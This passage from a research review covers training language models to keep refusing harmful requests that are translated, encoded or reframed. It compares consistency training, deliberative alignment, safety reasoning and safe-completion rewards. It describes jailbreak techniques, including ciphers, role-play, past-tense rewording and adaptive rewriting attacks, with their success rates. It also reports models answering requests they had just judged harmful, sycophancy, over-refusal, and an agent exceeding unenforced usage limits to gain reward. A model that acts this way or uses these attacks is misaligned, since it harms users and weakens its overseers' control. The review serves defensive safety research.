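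| 70B, original | 3.3 | 2.4 | 7.4 | 5.6 | 3.0 |
| 70B, refusals disabled | 81.1 | 72.1 | 73.3 | 57.3 | 67.9 |
| 70B, English only | 0.1 | 13.5 | 19.8 | 7.5 | 5.1 |
| 70B, all 12 languages | 0.0 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 70B, all except English | 2.4 | 0.4 | 4.2 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

Training in English alone removed most of the harmful answers in every language, but the larger model still answered about one in five harmful requests in Slovenian, compared with almost none in English. Training in all 12 languages nearly closed that gap, but it also used 12 times as many examples, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the added languages and how much from the added examples.

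The smaller model, with 8B parameters, does not fit this pattern. Krasnodębska and colleagues describe the 12-language data as best for both models, but it left the 8B model with the highest average of the four mixtures. English-only training may have done well on this model partly because it changed the language of the replies. After that training, the share of replies in the user's language fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A model that switches to English before responding behaves similarly to the imaginary model B.

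Disabling refusal may also leave much of the model's ability to refuse intact, so that a little English training restores it in every language. This can't fully explain the result, because the retrained 8B model gave far fewer harmful answers in Latvian than the original model did. But the training and test requests came from the same generating process, so the model may have learned to recognise their style.

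Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the 8B model on one language at a time. The model trained in English gave harmful answers to 6.2% of Latvian requests, while the one trained in Latvian gave them to 35% of English requests. Training often transferred better between related languages. The model trained in Portuguese gave harmful answers to 2.1% of Spanish requests and 23.7% of Slovak ones. But a developer could not have predicted the results from language families alone, because the model trained in French gave harmful answers to 13.4% of Italian requests and only 1.4% of Slovenian ones.

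These experiments did not pair harmful requests with similar harmless ones. Every preferred answer in the training data was a refusal, and the tests for side effects covered only general knowledge and fluency, so they do not show whether the models had begun to refuse harmless requests on sensitive subjects. The results agree with Neuwinger and colleagues' finding that safety training carries over to languages missing from the training data, but they do not show how much of the gain came from the models refusing more requests of every kind.

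### Taking the answer from the plain request

Augmentation requires someone to supply the right reply to each transformed request. Consistency training takes that reply from the model itself. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, describe a procedure with four steps:

1. The developer takes a plain request x and makes an altered version, T(x).
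2. The model, with its weights as they are before training, answers x. Call this answer y.
3. The developer keeps the pair if the model handled x well and T(x) badly.
4. Training adjusts the weights so that the model responds to T(x) as it did to x.

There are two main ways to carry out the last step. Output matching trains the model to write the same answer. If y₁, y₂ and so on are the fragments of y, the loss is

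L = −average over t of log P(yₜ | T(x), y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where P is the probability that the model being trained assigns to each fragment. Suppose the fragment that opens a refusal has a probability of 0.9 after the plain request but only 0.1 once someone has set the request inside a story. Its contribution to the loss is then −log 0.1, or 2.30. Raising the probability to 0.9 would reduce that to 0.11.

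Activation matching ignores the reply and works on the model's processing of the prompt. Its loss is

L = average over t and l of ‖hₜ,ₗ(T(x)) − h⁰ₜ,ₗ(x)‖²,

where hₜ,ₗ is the list of activations at position t and layer l, and h⁰ is the same list in the frozen, untrained model. The idea is that if the model represents the altered request in the same way as the plain one, the right reply should follow. In an early test, Irpan and colleagues copied activations from a neutral question into a small model's processing of a version in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The model then avoided the suggestion 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the copying.

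Activation matching is seriously limited for encoded requests because it requires corresponding positions in the two prompts. When Irpan and colleagues matched every position, the model's behaviour became unstable, so they matched only the stretch of text at the end that both prompts share. If a story is placed in front of a question, that stretch may include the whole question, but a question in reversed French shares almost nothing with the English original except the marker that ends the prompt. Output matching doesn't require corresponding positions, because the refusal or answer can be the same whatever form the request takes.

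### What the training gained and what it cost

Irpan and colleagues built their training pairs from a standard collection of harmful requests, which they altered with role-play, added text and long lists of harmless requests. Between 830 and 1,330 pairs remained after step 3, depending on the model. They tested the trained models on 3,108 altered harmful requests and on 191 harmless requests that look harmful.

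Output matching reduced the attack success rate on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9% on ClearHarm, one of the two sets of harmful requests. The next table shows averages across both harmful sets and across both harmless sets.

| Training of Gemini 2.5 Flash | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Activation matching | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| Output matching | 5.7% | 75.5% |
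| Both together | 6.6% | 75.7% |

Irpan and colleagues found that activation matching had no significant effect on refusals of harmless requests. The untrained model therefore probably answered close to 88% of them, which suggests that output matching lowered the rate by about a dozen percentage points. This estimate is rough because there were so few harmless requests. With milder settings of output matching, the model refused fewer harmless requests, but the safety gain was smaller.

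The filter in step 3 helps to explain the unwanted refusals. It kept only requests that the model had refused in plain form, so every target answer was a refusal. A model could fit those data perfectly by refusing anything inside a story. In principle, consistency training can also teach a model to answer harmless transformed requests, using its answers to the plain versions as targets, but these training sets contained no harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless examples would reduce the unwanted refusals.

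With the filter in place, output matching differs from ordinary augmentation only in that the current model writes the refusals. Irpan and colleagues tested whether this matters by training Gemini 2.5 Flash on replies from the older Gemini 2.0 Flash. On one set of harmless requests, the model trained on the older replies did significantly better. The main benefit probably came from training on refusals paired with altered requests, whichever model wrote the refusals.

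When Gemma 3 4B was trained to resist users' mistaken suggestions, output matching made its replies to the plain and altered prompts more alike but pushed the activations for those prompts further apart. Activation matching brought the activations closer together but hardly improved the output loss. Similar replies are therefore poor evidence that a model represents two forms of a request in the same way.

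Irpan and colleagues tested a mixture of alterations, some used in training and some not, but reported one figure for the whole mixture. The drop to 2.9% therefore does not show how well the model handled unfamiliar alterations or combinations of familiar ones.

### Training on the model's own replies

Output matching fixes the target answers before training starts. Once the model's behaviour has shifted, it may make mistakes that those answers never address. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, let the model write its own reply to the altered request at every stage of training. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the plain request, then scores each fragment of that reply. The score for fragment yₜ is

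δₜ = log P(yₜ | T(x), y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log P⁰(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where P⁰ is the frozen copy's probability. If the model opens with "Sure" with probability 0.8, and the frozen copy would have done so with probability 0.01, δ is log 80, or 4.38. Training reduces the average of δ, which makes such openings less likely. The method needs no written refusals, since the frozen copy's probabilities supply the whole signal.

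Han and colleagues trained three open models on 100 harmful requests set inside role-play or other scenarios, then tested them on 100 others framed in similar ways. In a harder, adaptive test, a second model had up to 40 attempts at each request and learned from the defended model's replies how to rewrite it. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests answered, followed by scores on general tests.

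| Model and training | Harmful, fixed test | Harmful, adaptive test | Science | Mathematics | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, untrained | 31.6 | 95 | 40.9 | 89.2 | 84.3 |
| Qwen3 4B, output matching | 0.0 | 16.9 | 39.4 | 87.6 | 45.3 |
| Qwen3 4B, on-policy | 0.0 | 0.0 | 43.4 | 88.6 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3 8B, untrained | 37.8 | 100 | 57.1 | 80.8 | 84.1 |
| Qwen3 8B, output matching | 4.1 | 12.0 | 16.7 | 57.4 | 76.9 |
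| Qwen3 8B, on-policy | 0.0 | 1.2 | 37.9 | 59.2 | 76.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, untrained | 36.2 | 94 | 62.6 | 90.6 | 74.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, output matching | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 6.8 | 10.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, on-policy | 1.1 | 0.0 | 57.6 | 88.4 | 62.1 |

The fixed test hardly distinguished the two methods, but the adaptive test did for both Qwen models. The adaptive test is also better evidence of generalisation because the second model could look for framings that the training had missed. These framings were all rewordings and scenarios in ordinary language. Neither the training nor the tests included encodings, so the near-zero rates were measured only on new examples of the kind of transformation used in training.

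After output matching, GPT-OSS-20B had a perfect safety score but lost most of its other abilities. Han and colleagues also report that the model refused many more harmless requests.

On-policy training caused smaller capability losses than output matching, but they were not always minimal, despite the paper's title. Qwen3 8B lost 19 points on science and 22 on mathematics. Output matching also used a learning rate ten times as high, so its larger losses may have come partly from that rather than from the fixed answers.

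### Which part of the network to match

Activation matching acts on the running total passed from layer to layer in a transformer. Each layer adds to this total in two stages. Attention gathers information from other positions in the text, and then a small network called an MLP processes the result at each position separately. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) tried matching each stage on its own.

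For the MLP, their loss is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the activations on the plain and altered prompts, averaged over layers and positions. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, whatever their size, so the loss is then zero. For attention, they compared how each position divides its attention among the others in the two prompts, using a standard measure of distance between probability distributions. Both losses again require the two prompts to have some text in common.

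Across five open models, matching attention reduced harmful answers to altered requests the most, though its lead over ordinary activation matching was within the margin of error. Irpan and colleagues found the reverse order in Gemini, where output matching was much more effective. The best method may depend on the model as well as the alteration.

Gautam and colleagues tested whether training on one example of an alteration transfers to others of the same kind. They placed biographical facts about a historical figure before a question, which can lead a model to answer as that person. They trained on facts about a single notorious figure and tested on 44 real and fictional characters, 43 of them new. Output matching stopped the model from adopting any of the identities without harming its ordinary good behaviour. Matching the MLP also stopped the impersonation, but made replies worse when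 the character was benign.

Transfer between different kinds of failure was less reliable. Gautam and colleagues trained Gemma 3 27B against one failure at a time and tested it on four. Lower numbers are better throughout:

- Sycophancy is the tendency to adopt a user's wrong answer, relative to the untrained model.
- Harmful answers are the share of harmful requests that the model answers.
- Frustration is a judge model's rating, from 0 to 10, of the distress in replies after repeated rejection by the user.
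- Forced openings are the extra harmful answers that appear when someone else supplies the first words of the model's reply.

| Failure used in training | Sycophancy | Harmful answers | Frustration | Forced openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.50 | 0.52 |
| Sycophancy (MLP matching) | 0.04 | 0.47 | 5.91 | 0.34 |
| Altered harmful requests (output matching) | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
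| Frustration (output matching) | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

Training against frustration raised the share of harmful requests the model answered from 49% to 87%. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to stay calm and keep helping under pressure, which is the wrong response to a dangerous request. Training against sycophancy made frustration worse, and so did all three forms of internal matching when trained on frustration itself.

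Gautam and colleagues interpret the improvements as a sign that some failures share a structure, in which misleading context pushes the model off course. The third row of results casts doubt on this interpretation as stated. Training on altered harmful requests greatly reduced sycophancy and frustration, but harmful answers to such requests did not fall at all, so the model did not become more resistant to the alterations it had trained on. The results in the table also come from a single model.

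Training a model to "respond as you would without this context" teaches it a particular behaviour, such as declining or persisting, rather than one general skill. That behaviour carries over to new cases, but it helps only where it is right.

### When the plain answer is wrong

Consistency training relies on the model already responding well to the plain request. If the model gives a harmful answer in English, training it to respond the same way in French teaches it to give the harmful answer there too. Irpan and colleagues avoided this by discarding such requests, so their training does not correct the model's failures in plain English.

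Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, examined the danger in 108 models that they had deliberately trained to misbehave. They applied seven forms of consistency training, including output and activation matching. The others mostly used a model's own confidence or judgment to choose or revise its answers, then trained it on the results. The training tended to reduce cheating on tasks and the broad misconduct that can follow from narrow harmful training, but it usually made sycophancy worse. Sycophancy fell in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method.

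Their explanation is that consistency reinforces a model's most stable behaviour. A fault that appears only under some wordings tends to weaken, while one that appears under all of them becomes more firmly fixed. They prove a simple version of this for methods that choose the highest-scoring of several answers. If misbehaviour becomes more likely as the score rises, choosing the top answer increases it, and choosing from more answers increases it further. If misbehaviour becomes less likely, the effect reverses.

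Retraining the models on their own outputs, without selecting among them, accounted for much of the improvement in the unstable faults, so selection explained less than the theory might suggest. An experiment on refusal would need the same control to show that its gains came from pairing plain requests with transformed ones.

### Changes that training did not include

Adversarial training is a more aggressive form of augmentation. It searches for changes that fool the current model, trains on them, and repeats, rather than applying a fixed list of alterations. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) measured how well the resulting resistance generalizes. They mainly studied models of 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters that classify text into categories such as spam and not spam. The changes were short strings of characters that, when added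 to the end of a text, made the model choose the wrong category.

On several tasks, five rounds of this training cut the success rate of such strings from above 90% to below 20%. Howe and colleagues then varied the test:

- Against strings from a different and weaker search method, classifiers of every size kept their resistance.
- Against strings inserted nine-tenths of the way through the text, large classifiers kept most of it, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving.
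- Against strings at the start of the text, resistance did not carry over effectively at any size.

Training large classifiers on a weak method also gave them little protection against a strong one. The results for the start of the text come from one run per setting, but they agree with Pruthi and colleagues' finding that a model may fail to apply a familiar operation in an unfamiliar position. An alteration can be new to a model even when only its position has changed. Larger models tolerate more of these changes, but not all of them.

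Unlike translation or encoding, the strings leave the original text readable and add noise to it. A classifier can learn to ignore noise at the end of a text, but it has to undo the reversal of a sentence. Howe and colleagues' results on transfer also come from classifiers, not from chat models that refuse. *Misaligned Roles, Misplaced Images* (2025) reports that, in models that handle images as well as text, adversarial training on changes to prompt structure reduced harmful answers in all eight settings tested.

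### The same permission in different words

A model that ignores changes in form must still respond to changes in meaning. The experiments with consistency training mostly test these two abilities on unrelated sets of requests. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) tested both on the same tasks, though with permissions instead of refusals.

Shen trained Qwen3.5 4B as an agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools. In one kind of task, the agent completed jobs partly by sending requests to an external service. Its instructions limited how many requests it could send, but the software did not enforce the limit, and exceeding it let the agent finish more work and earn a higher reward. Shen compared reinforcement learning on this reward alone with a version that subtracted 1 point whenever the record of the agent's actions showed a violation.

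Each task came in two versions that differed only in what the instructions allowed.

| Result | Before training | Reward alone | Reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted: broke the rules | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Restricted: finished within the rules | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Expanded: made lawful use of the larger allowance | 68.8% | 100% | 93.8% |
| Expanded: useful work done, out of 1 | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

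The agent trained with the penalty did well in both the restricted and expanded versions. An agent that had learned only to use the service sparingly would have done well only in the restricted one. In one pair of tasks, the trained agent sent 9 requests under the tighter limit and 17 under the looser one, and the work it completed rose from 0.708 to 1.

Shen then gave the agents 24 new tasks that stated the permission in different but equivalent words. The penalty-trained agent still committed fewer profitable violations than the one trained on reward alone. The same was true under a rule absent from its training, which gave each account its own limit and did not let it borrow from the others. The training therefore carried over to some extent when the wording changed. The agent also still responded to what the instructions permitted, since it used the extra allowance when they allowed more.

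Another test combined requirements for agents that had learned about resource limits but not about evidence that goes out of date. On new tasks in which approval rules changed partway through, agents trained with penalties finished 89.1% of tasks within the rules, compared with 53.1% for agents trained with reward alone. When a task combined changing evidence with changing permissions, the improvement was only 10.9 percentage points. The smaller gain could reflect poor handling of the combination or a high starting rate that left less room to improve.

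These results come from one small model, and the permissions were always in readable language. A program could also check exactly whether the agent had exceeded its limit and should be penalized, but refusal training has no exact test for whether a request is harmful. Even so, the paired design would suit refusal training, with a transformed harmful request and its harmless counterpart in place of the two permissions.

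### The missing test of combinations

None of these experiments trains refusal on single transformations and then tests it on combinations withheld from training. A limited search of the literature found no study that does, though newer or less visible work may exist. The closest is an image experiment by Mason and colleagues, in which a penalty for inconsistency helped only slightly with combined distortions.

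A direct test could be small. Six transformations that a model can already read give 30 ordered pairs. Researchers could train a model on harmful requests and matched harmless ones under each transformation alone, then test it on every pair whose combined effect differs from that of any single transformation. They could train a second model on the same number of examples, including some of the pairs, to see whether training on a few combinations helps with the rest. Measuring how well each model decodes harmless text would distinguish refusals from failures to read the request.

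The results would also show where a failure arises. If the error rate on reversed French were no higher than the sum of the rates for French and reversed English, those separate errors might account for all of it. A much higher rate would suggest that the model had learned to handle reversal in English but not in French.

If the failures were common, output matching would make it easy to train on combinations, because the response to the plain request could serve as the target for any number of transformed versions. The developer could also train the model one step at a time, for example to respond to reversed French as it responds to French. That would target the condition missing from the short mathematical argument for invariance, though the number of combinations to cover would still grow as more encodings were stacked.

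## Training a model to reason about a request or to judge its own answer

A developer who cannot train on every combination of encodings might train the model to undo them. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they reply, usually out of the user's sight. If such a model received the balloon question in reversed French, it could write out the French, translate it into English, and judge the result as it would any other question. The imaginary model B works this way, handling an unfamiliar combination as two familiar tasks followed by a plain request.

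Writing out the steps helped the small transformers that applied functions in sequence and the Llama model that had learned a letter code. It also lets a model finish decoding before it starts its reply.

But decoding errors accumulate. If a model undoes each encoding correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it recovers only 86% of requests that have three layers of encoding. A model that has written out a harmful request in plain English may also then answer it.

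### Teaching the rules along with the verdicts

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained o1, one of the first commercial reasoning models. The training had four steps:

1. Developers trained a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
2. They placed the relevant part of OpenAI's written safety policy in front of each safety-related request, and the model wrote out its reasoning and an answer.
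3. A judge model that could see the policy filtered these examples. The developers then removed the policy text and fine-tuned the model on the request, reasoning and answer that remained.
4. They continued with reinforcement learning, in which a judge with access to the policy scored the answers.

The prompts in step 3 no longer contain the policy, so the model has to learn it and recall the relevant part. OpenAI argues that ordinary refusal training, which supplies only verdicts, forces a model to work out the underlying standards from examples.

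The announcement includes one encoded request. A user wrote a request for help evading the police in a simple letter-shift code and told the model to answer without printing the decoded message. In its reasoning, o1 decoded the text, matched the request to a rule against facilitating wrongdoing, considered the added instruction, and refused. The request had depth two because it combined an encoding with added framing. This is a single example that OpenAI selected, so it shows that a model can reason this way, but not how often it does.

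The technical paper behind the announcement also describes an ablation, a training run with one ingredient removed, which in this case was the encoded and non-English examples in the safety data. The model would still have seen other languages and simple codes in its general training, so the ablation tests whether its judgment extends to requests in forms it can read but has not been trained to refuse. The announcement reports "strong generalization" to safety scenarios outside the training data, but gives no scores. Even a perfect score would only show that the model can handle new kinds of transformation, not whether it can handle several combined.

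OpenAI also compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. At a given level of over-refusal, o1 was better at refusing disguised harmful requests, but these models differ in much more than their safety training. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *On Deliberative Alignment* that people had designed the disguises in these tests against models that don't reason about policy. New disguises could target the reasoning.

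*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes the unsafe behaviour that remains after this kind of training to the base model, the model as it was before safety training. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”*, from BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, suggests that reasoning models tend to reason in the language of the prompt, so a model that has practised safety reasoning only in English may have to do it in French for the first time when it receives a French request. It proposes translating the reasoning in the training data as well as the requests. BlueDot presents this as an interpretation that fits its results, not as a proof.

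### The same harmful requests, with and without reasoning

In *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled comparison on open models. They started with Llama 3.1 models that had no safety training and trained two versions of each on 5,000 harmful requests, all in plain form, and 30,000 ordinary ones. One version learned to refuse the harmful requests directly, and the other learned to reason before refusing.

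The researchers used GPT-4o to produce the reasoning, giving it each harmful request with guidelines for breaking the problem into steps, exploring several approaches, reflecting on its progress and rating the safety of its reasoning from 0 to 1. It then had to check those ratings before writing its final answer. One model confirmed that the reasoning followed the guidelines, and another confirmed that the reply was safe. As in OpenAI's method, the researchers then deleted the guidelines and trained the Llama models to produce the reasoning and refusal from the request alone. OpenAI's policies specify how to respond to each category of request, whereas these guidelines describe how to think about any request.

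The tests used disguises that were absent from training. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered.

| Test | 8B, direct refusal | 8B, reasoning | 70B, direct refusal | 70B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 3.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Popular role-play prompts | 45.5 | 4.0 | 70.0 | 4.0 |
| Conversation presented as a cipher | 58.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 | 0.0 |
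| Request put in the past tense | 50.0 | 17.0 | 40.0 | 19.0 |
| Persuasive scenario | 92.0 | 44.0 | 72.0 | 38.0 |

Reasoning helped on every test. The persuasive scenarios remained the hardest, but they included only 50 requests, so their rates could be off by more than ten points. The drop to zero on the cipher test is not evidence about how the model handles encodings, because the model is only told that the conversation is in cipher, while the text is in ordinary language.

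The direct-refusal models are also a weak baseline. Meta's chat version of Llama 3 8B, with its standard safety training, answered only 2% of the role-play requests and none on the cipher test. When Wang, Qin and colleagues added reasoning to that model, harmful answers fell from 21% to 6% on the past-tense test but only from 32% to 26% on the persuasive one. Two methods that train a model's internal activations cut harmful answers on the persuasive test to 4% or less. An earlier draft, *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge* (2025), attributed the shortfall to guidelines that covered only general reasoning. The final version tested this by adding guidelines on matters such as the user's intent and the model's role. Harmful answers to persuasive requests then fell from 44% to 30% in the 8B model trained from the base version.

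The quality of the reasoning mattered too. When a smaller open model wrote the training reasoning instead of GPT-4o, the trained 8B model answered 64% of past-tense requests, worse than the 50% after direct refusal training. Some of the benefit in the main runs may therefore come from copying a stronger model's judgment rather than from reasoning itself.

In a harder test, a second model kept rewriting each request until the target model answered or the attempts ran out. The 8B reasoning model still answered 68% of these requests and the 70B one 58%, compared with 96% and 94% for the direct-refusal models. Adding an instruction to stay alert to harm even in imaginary situations cut the reasoning models' rates to 14% and 4% but barely helped the direct-refusal models. The researchers wrote that instruction after noticing that most successful rewrites used invented roles or scenarios, so the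 lower rates reflect a fix for a known weakness rather than generalisation.

### Why direct refusals might teach shortcuts

Wang, Qin and colleagues argue that the direct-refusal models already had enough knowledge to refuse the disguised requests. They sampled N replies to each request and counted the model as successful if at least one was safe. With 64 replies, the 8B model's failure rate fell from 45.5% to 5% on the role-play prompts and from 92% to 32% on the persuasive ones.

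This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that refused any prompt 5% of the time at random would produce at least one refusal in 64 replies about 96% of the time. The researchers did not sample replies to disguised harmless requests, which would have shown whether the rare refusals were a response to harm. An attacker who can try 64 times can also use the most harmful reply. The result does show that the model could produce safe replies, so training had some to reinforce.

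To explain why those replies were rare, the researchers borrow an informal bound from work on moving a classifier to new data:

error on new forms ≤ error on training forms + distance between the two + remainder.

The distance measures how far the model's internal representations of the new requests are from those of the training requests, and the remainder reflects the limits of the model. Direct refusal training makes the first term small but doesn't control this distance, because a model can tie a stock refusal to surface features of the training requests. Reasoning about intent and consequences should bring the representations of differently worded requests closer together, because the same considerations apply to all of them.

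The researchers plotted the models' activations in two dimensions. After direct refusal training, the activations for disguised harmful requests overlapped with those for harmless ones, while after reasoning training they lay closer to those for plain harmful requests. The plots are consistent with the explanation, but they compress thousands of dimensions into two and can't show that the overlap caused the harmful answers.

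### Reading the request correctly and answering it anyway

Reasoning alone sometimes made almost no difference. Wang, Qin and colleagues developed their guidelines in stages, using 800 harmful requests and an 8B model. On the role-play prompts, the model answered 31.5% of harmful requests after direct refusal training and 30% after training with step-by-step reasoning. Adding reflection and safety ratings reduced this to 11%, and requiring the model to consult its ratings before answering reduced it to 4.5%. In one example from the stage that added ratings, the model described its draft as extremely harmful, rated it 0.0 for safety, and then gave the harmful answer. On the cipher test, by contrast, reasoning alone cut harmful answers from 50% to 2.5%.

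The training on trick questions by Wang, Xu and colleagues points to the same step, although it doesn't teach a model to refuse anything. The researchers took 72,000 questions from posts on Ruozhiba, a Chinese forum known for absurd logic, and had the model write its own answer to each. They then gave a frozen copy of the model the same question with a note explaining the trap, and trained the model to bring its probabilities for each token of its answer closer to the copy's. Han and colleagues' consistency training works in much the same way, except that their frozen copy is given the plain request.

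Some models then received ordinary safety training on 2,538 harmful requests and 2,538 harmless ones on sensitive subjects. None of these requests came from the disguised categories in the source collection. The table shows results for three reasoning models. The first number in each cell is the percentage of disguised harmful requests in WildJailbreak, a public test set, that drew an unsafe or borderline answer. The second is the percentage of harmless but dangerous-sounding questions that the model refused.

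| Model | As released | Trick questions | Safety training | Trick questions, then safety training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 83 / 5 | 72 / 4 | 83 / 8 | 73 / 8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 82 / 4 | 64 / 2 | 74 / 7 | 53 / 9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 77 / 4 | 47 / 2 | 65 / 6 | 41 / 8 |

On this test, training on trick questions alone did better than safety training alone in all three models, and it also lowered refusals of harmless questions. On a second test set, Strata-Sword, safety training alone did better. Adding training on trick questions before safety training reduced harmful answers in all nine combinations of model and test, by 12 percentage points on average, but it raised refusals of harmless questions by 1 or 2 points.

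The experiment had no control that applied the same training method to ordinary questions, so the gain could come partly from the method rather than the trick questions. The researchers also classed 681 of the trick questions, just under 1%, as safety-related, and did not repeat the training without those 681. They ran each setting only once.

To find the source of the improvement, Wang, Xu and colleagues compared models given only safety training with models trained on trick questions first. Another model, not told which training had been used, assessed the written reasoning on about 470 disguised requests per model. Adding the trick questions changed the share of cases in which the reasoning correctly identified the requested action by 2 percentage points or less. The share in which it also applied a safety rule before planning a harmful answer rose by 14 to 16 points.

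So the models with extra training were more likely to follow their safety judgment when answering, but no better at working out what a disguised request meant. This doesn't fit well with the reason for using trick questions, which was to practise looking beneath the surface of a request. It also limits how much the method can help with encoded requests, since a model that can't read a code gains little from being more ready to act on its judgment.

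### Judging the answer

In the experiments so far, the model mainly learns to judge the request, but it can also learn to judge the answer it is about to give. SInternal, a method that Wang, Xu and colleagues reproduced for comparison, first trains a model to criticise its own answers and label them safe or unsafe. It then uses reinforcement learning to reward safe answers to harmful requests. Answers to harmless requests are rewarded only if they are safe and do not refuse.

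Unsafe or borderline answers on WildJailbreak fell from 82% to 2% in Qwen3 4B and from 77% to 1% in Qwen3 8B, while refusals of harmless questions stayed near 4%. These figures overstate the method's benefit, because the training used requests from the same collection and the judge that assigned the rewards also scored the test. On a set of multi-turn conversations, the rates fell less, from 63% to 17% in the 4B model and from 65% to 21% in the 8B model.

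OpenAI built a reward for good answers into the training of GPT-5. The safe-completion method that Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues describe keeps the policy-based reasoning of deliberative alignment, but changes the reward in reinforcement learning to

r = h · s,

where h is the answer's helpfulness and s its safety, both between 0 and 1. Suppose full instructions for something dangerous score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, while a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a refusal that explains the risk and suggests a lawful alternative scores 0.6 and 1. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to be as useful as it can without being unsafe. Helpfulness here includes indirect help, such as a clear explanation or a better alternative.

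The researchers were motivated by a model's failure to respond consistently when a request was reworded. They wrote two versions of a request for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic device and gave both to o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained to refuse. It answered the version that read like an engineering problem and refused the blunter one. GPT-5 withheld the details when given the version that o3 had answered, and offered general safety guidance.

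Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training and tested them on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The model trained to give safe completions was safer on requests whose intent was unclear and about equally safe on clearly harmless or malicious ones. Its safe answers to malicious requests scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale.

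Human reviewers, working without OpenAI's policy, compared the two models on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal model, and the share they rated clearly unsafe was a third lower for the safe-completion model. They also found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. On malicious prompts about illicit activity, however, OpenAI's automatic graders found the safe-completion model slightly less safe, which the researchers think was mostly due to less serious failures.

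### Whether judging the answer removes the dependence on form

There is a good argument that judging the reply should work even when a request is encoded in several ways at once. Even if a user writes a question in reversed French, a dangerous reply in plain English looks the same as it would after a plain question. A judge that scores only the reply therefore gives it the same score whatever the form of the request. This helps with training because the developer can stack any number of encodings on a request and use the judge to score the reply, without writing a separate target answer for each combination.

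Scoring answers the same way however the request is encoded does not guarantee that the model will respond safely to every encoding. The judge operates during training, but in use the model still produces its reply from the transformed request. If training never included reversed French, the model has never lost a reward for a harmful answer to it. Training can improve responses to unfamiliar encodings only if the model has learned a general habit of checking its answer before giving it, and no experiment has tested whether safe-completion training creates that habit.

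OpenAI's judges also base both the safety and the helpfulness score on the prompt as well as the answer, and the policy calls for a refusal when the user states an intention to cause harm, even if the information is otherwise permissible. This is sensible because an answer like "yes, that would work" can be harmless or dangerous depending on the question. But a judge that cannot decode an encoded prompt would miss that context. In training or testing, the developer can solve this by giving the judge the original request. Wang, Qin and colleagues did so when scoring their tests, pairing each reply with the plain harmful request instead of the disguised version.

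A user can also ask for an encoded reply, which must be decoded before it can be judged. A model that drafts its answer in plain language before encoding it could check the draft. This is another reason to have the model judge its answer as it reasons, instead of relying only on a filter on the final text.

### Computation, unnecessary refusals and combinations

Reasoning takes extra computation on every request, including the great majority that are harmless, and the returns diminish. Mowshowitz notes that o1's safety results improved somewhat with more reasoning on a logarithmic scale, so each further gain requires multiplying the computation. But recognising harm early can also reduce computation. Wang, Xu and colleagues compared safety-trained models with models given extra training on trick questions. For disguised requests that the former answered and the latter refused, the median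 response fell from over 600 tokens to under 300. These requests were selected because the outcome changed, so they do not show the average effect on computation.

Measured over-refusal was modest: the reasoning model of Wang, Qin and colleagues answered 92% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, compared with 95% for Meta's chat version of Llama 3 8B. Its larger-scale training also left average scores on coding, mathematics and tool use slightly higher than direct refusal training did. However, these questions were not encoded, and reasoning could make over-refusal worse for encoded ones if the model treats the encoding as evidence of bad intent. In OpenAI's example, o1 inferred from the letter-shift code that the user was probably trying to get around its policy. That was reasonable for that request, but the same inference could lead a model to refuse the balloon question when it is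 encoded.

None of these studies tested combinations of changes in a controlled way. Some of their prompts contain more than one change, such as the cipher test, which combines role-play with sample exchanges, but Wang, Qin and colleagues did not test those parts separately or vary how many were combined. Their comparison shows that training a model to reason about plain harmful requests can improve its refusals under several unfamiliar framings in ordinary language.

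Written reasoning would make a test of combined encodings easier to interpret. A researcher could check whether the model had recovered the plain request and identified the harm, and whether its answer followed from that. The reasoning might still be misleading, since small transformers sometimes reached correct results after writing incorrect intermediate steps. A model could likewise refuse for reasons it doesn't write down.

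## Whether models represent harm independently of form

A model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer and position in the text, can reveal information missing from its written reasoning. If a harmful request produced the same signal in plain English and in reversed French, and harmless requests in either form did not produce it, the model would be representing harm separately from form. Researchers look for such signals with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations.

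### How a probe works

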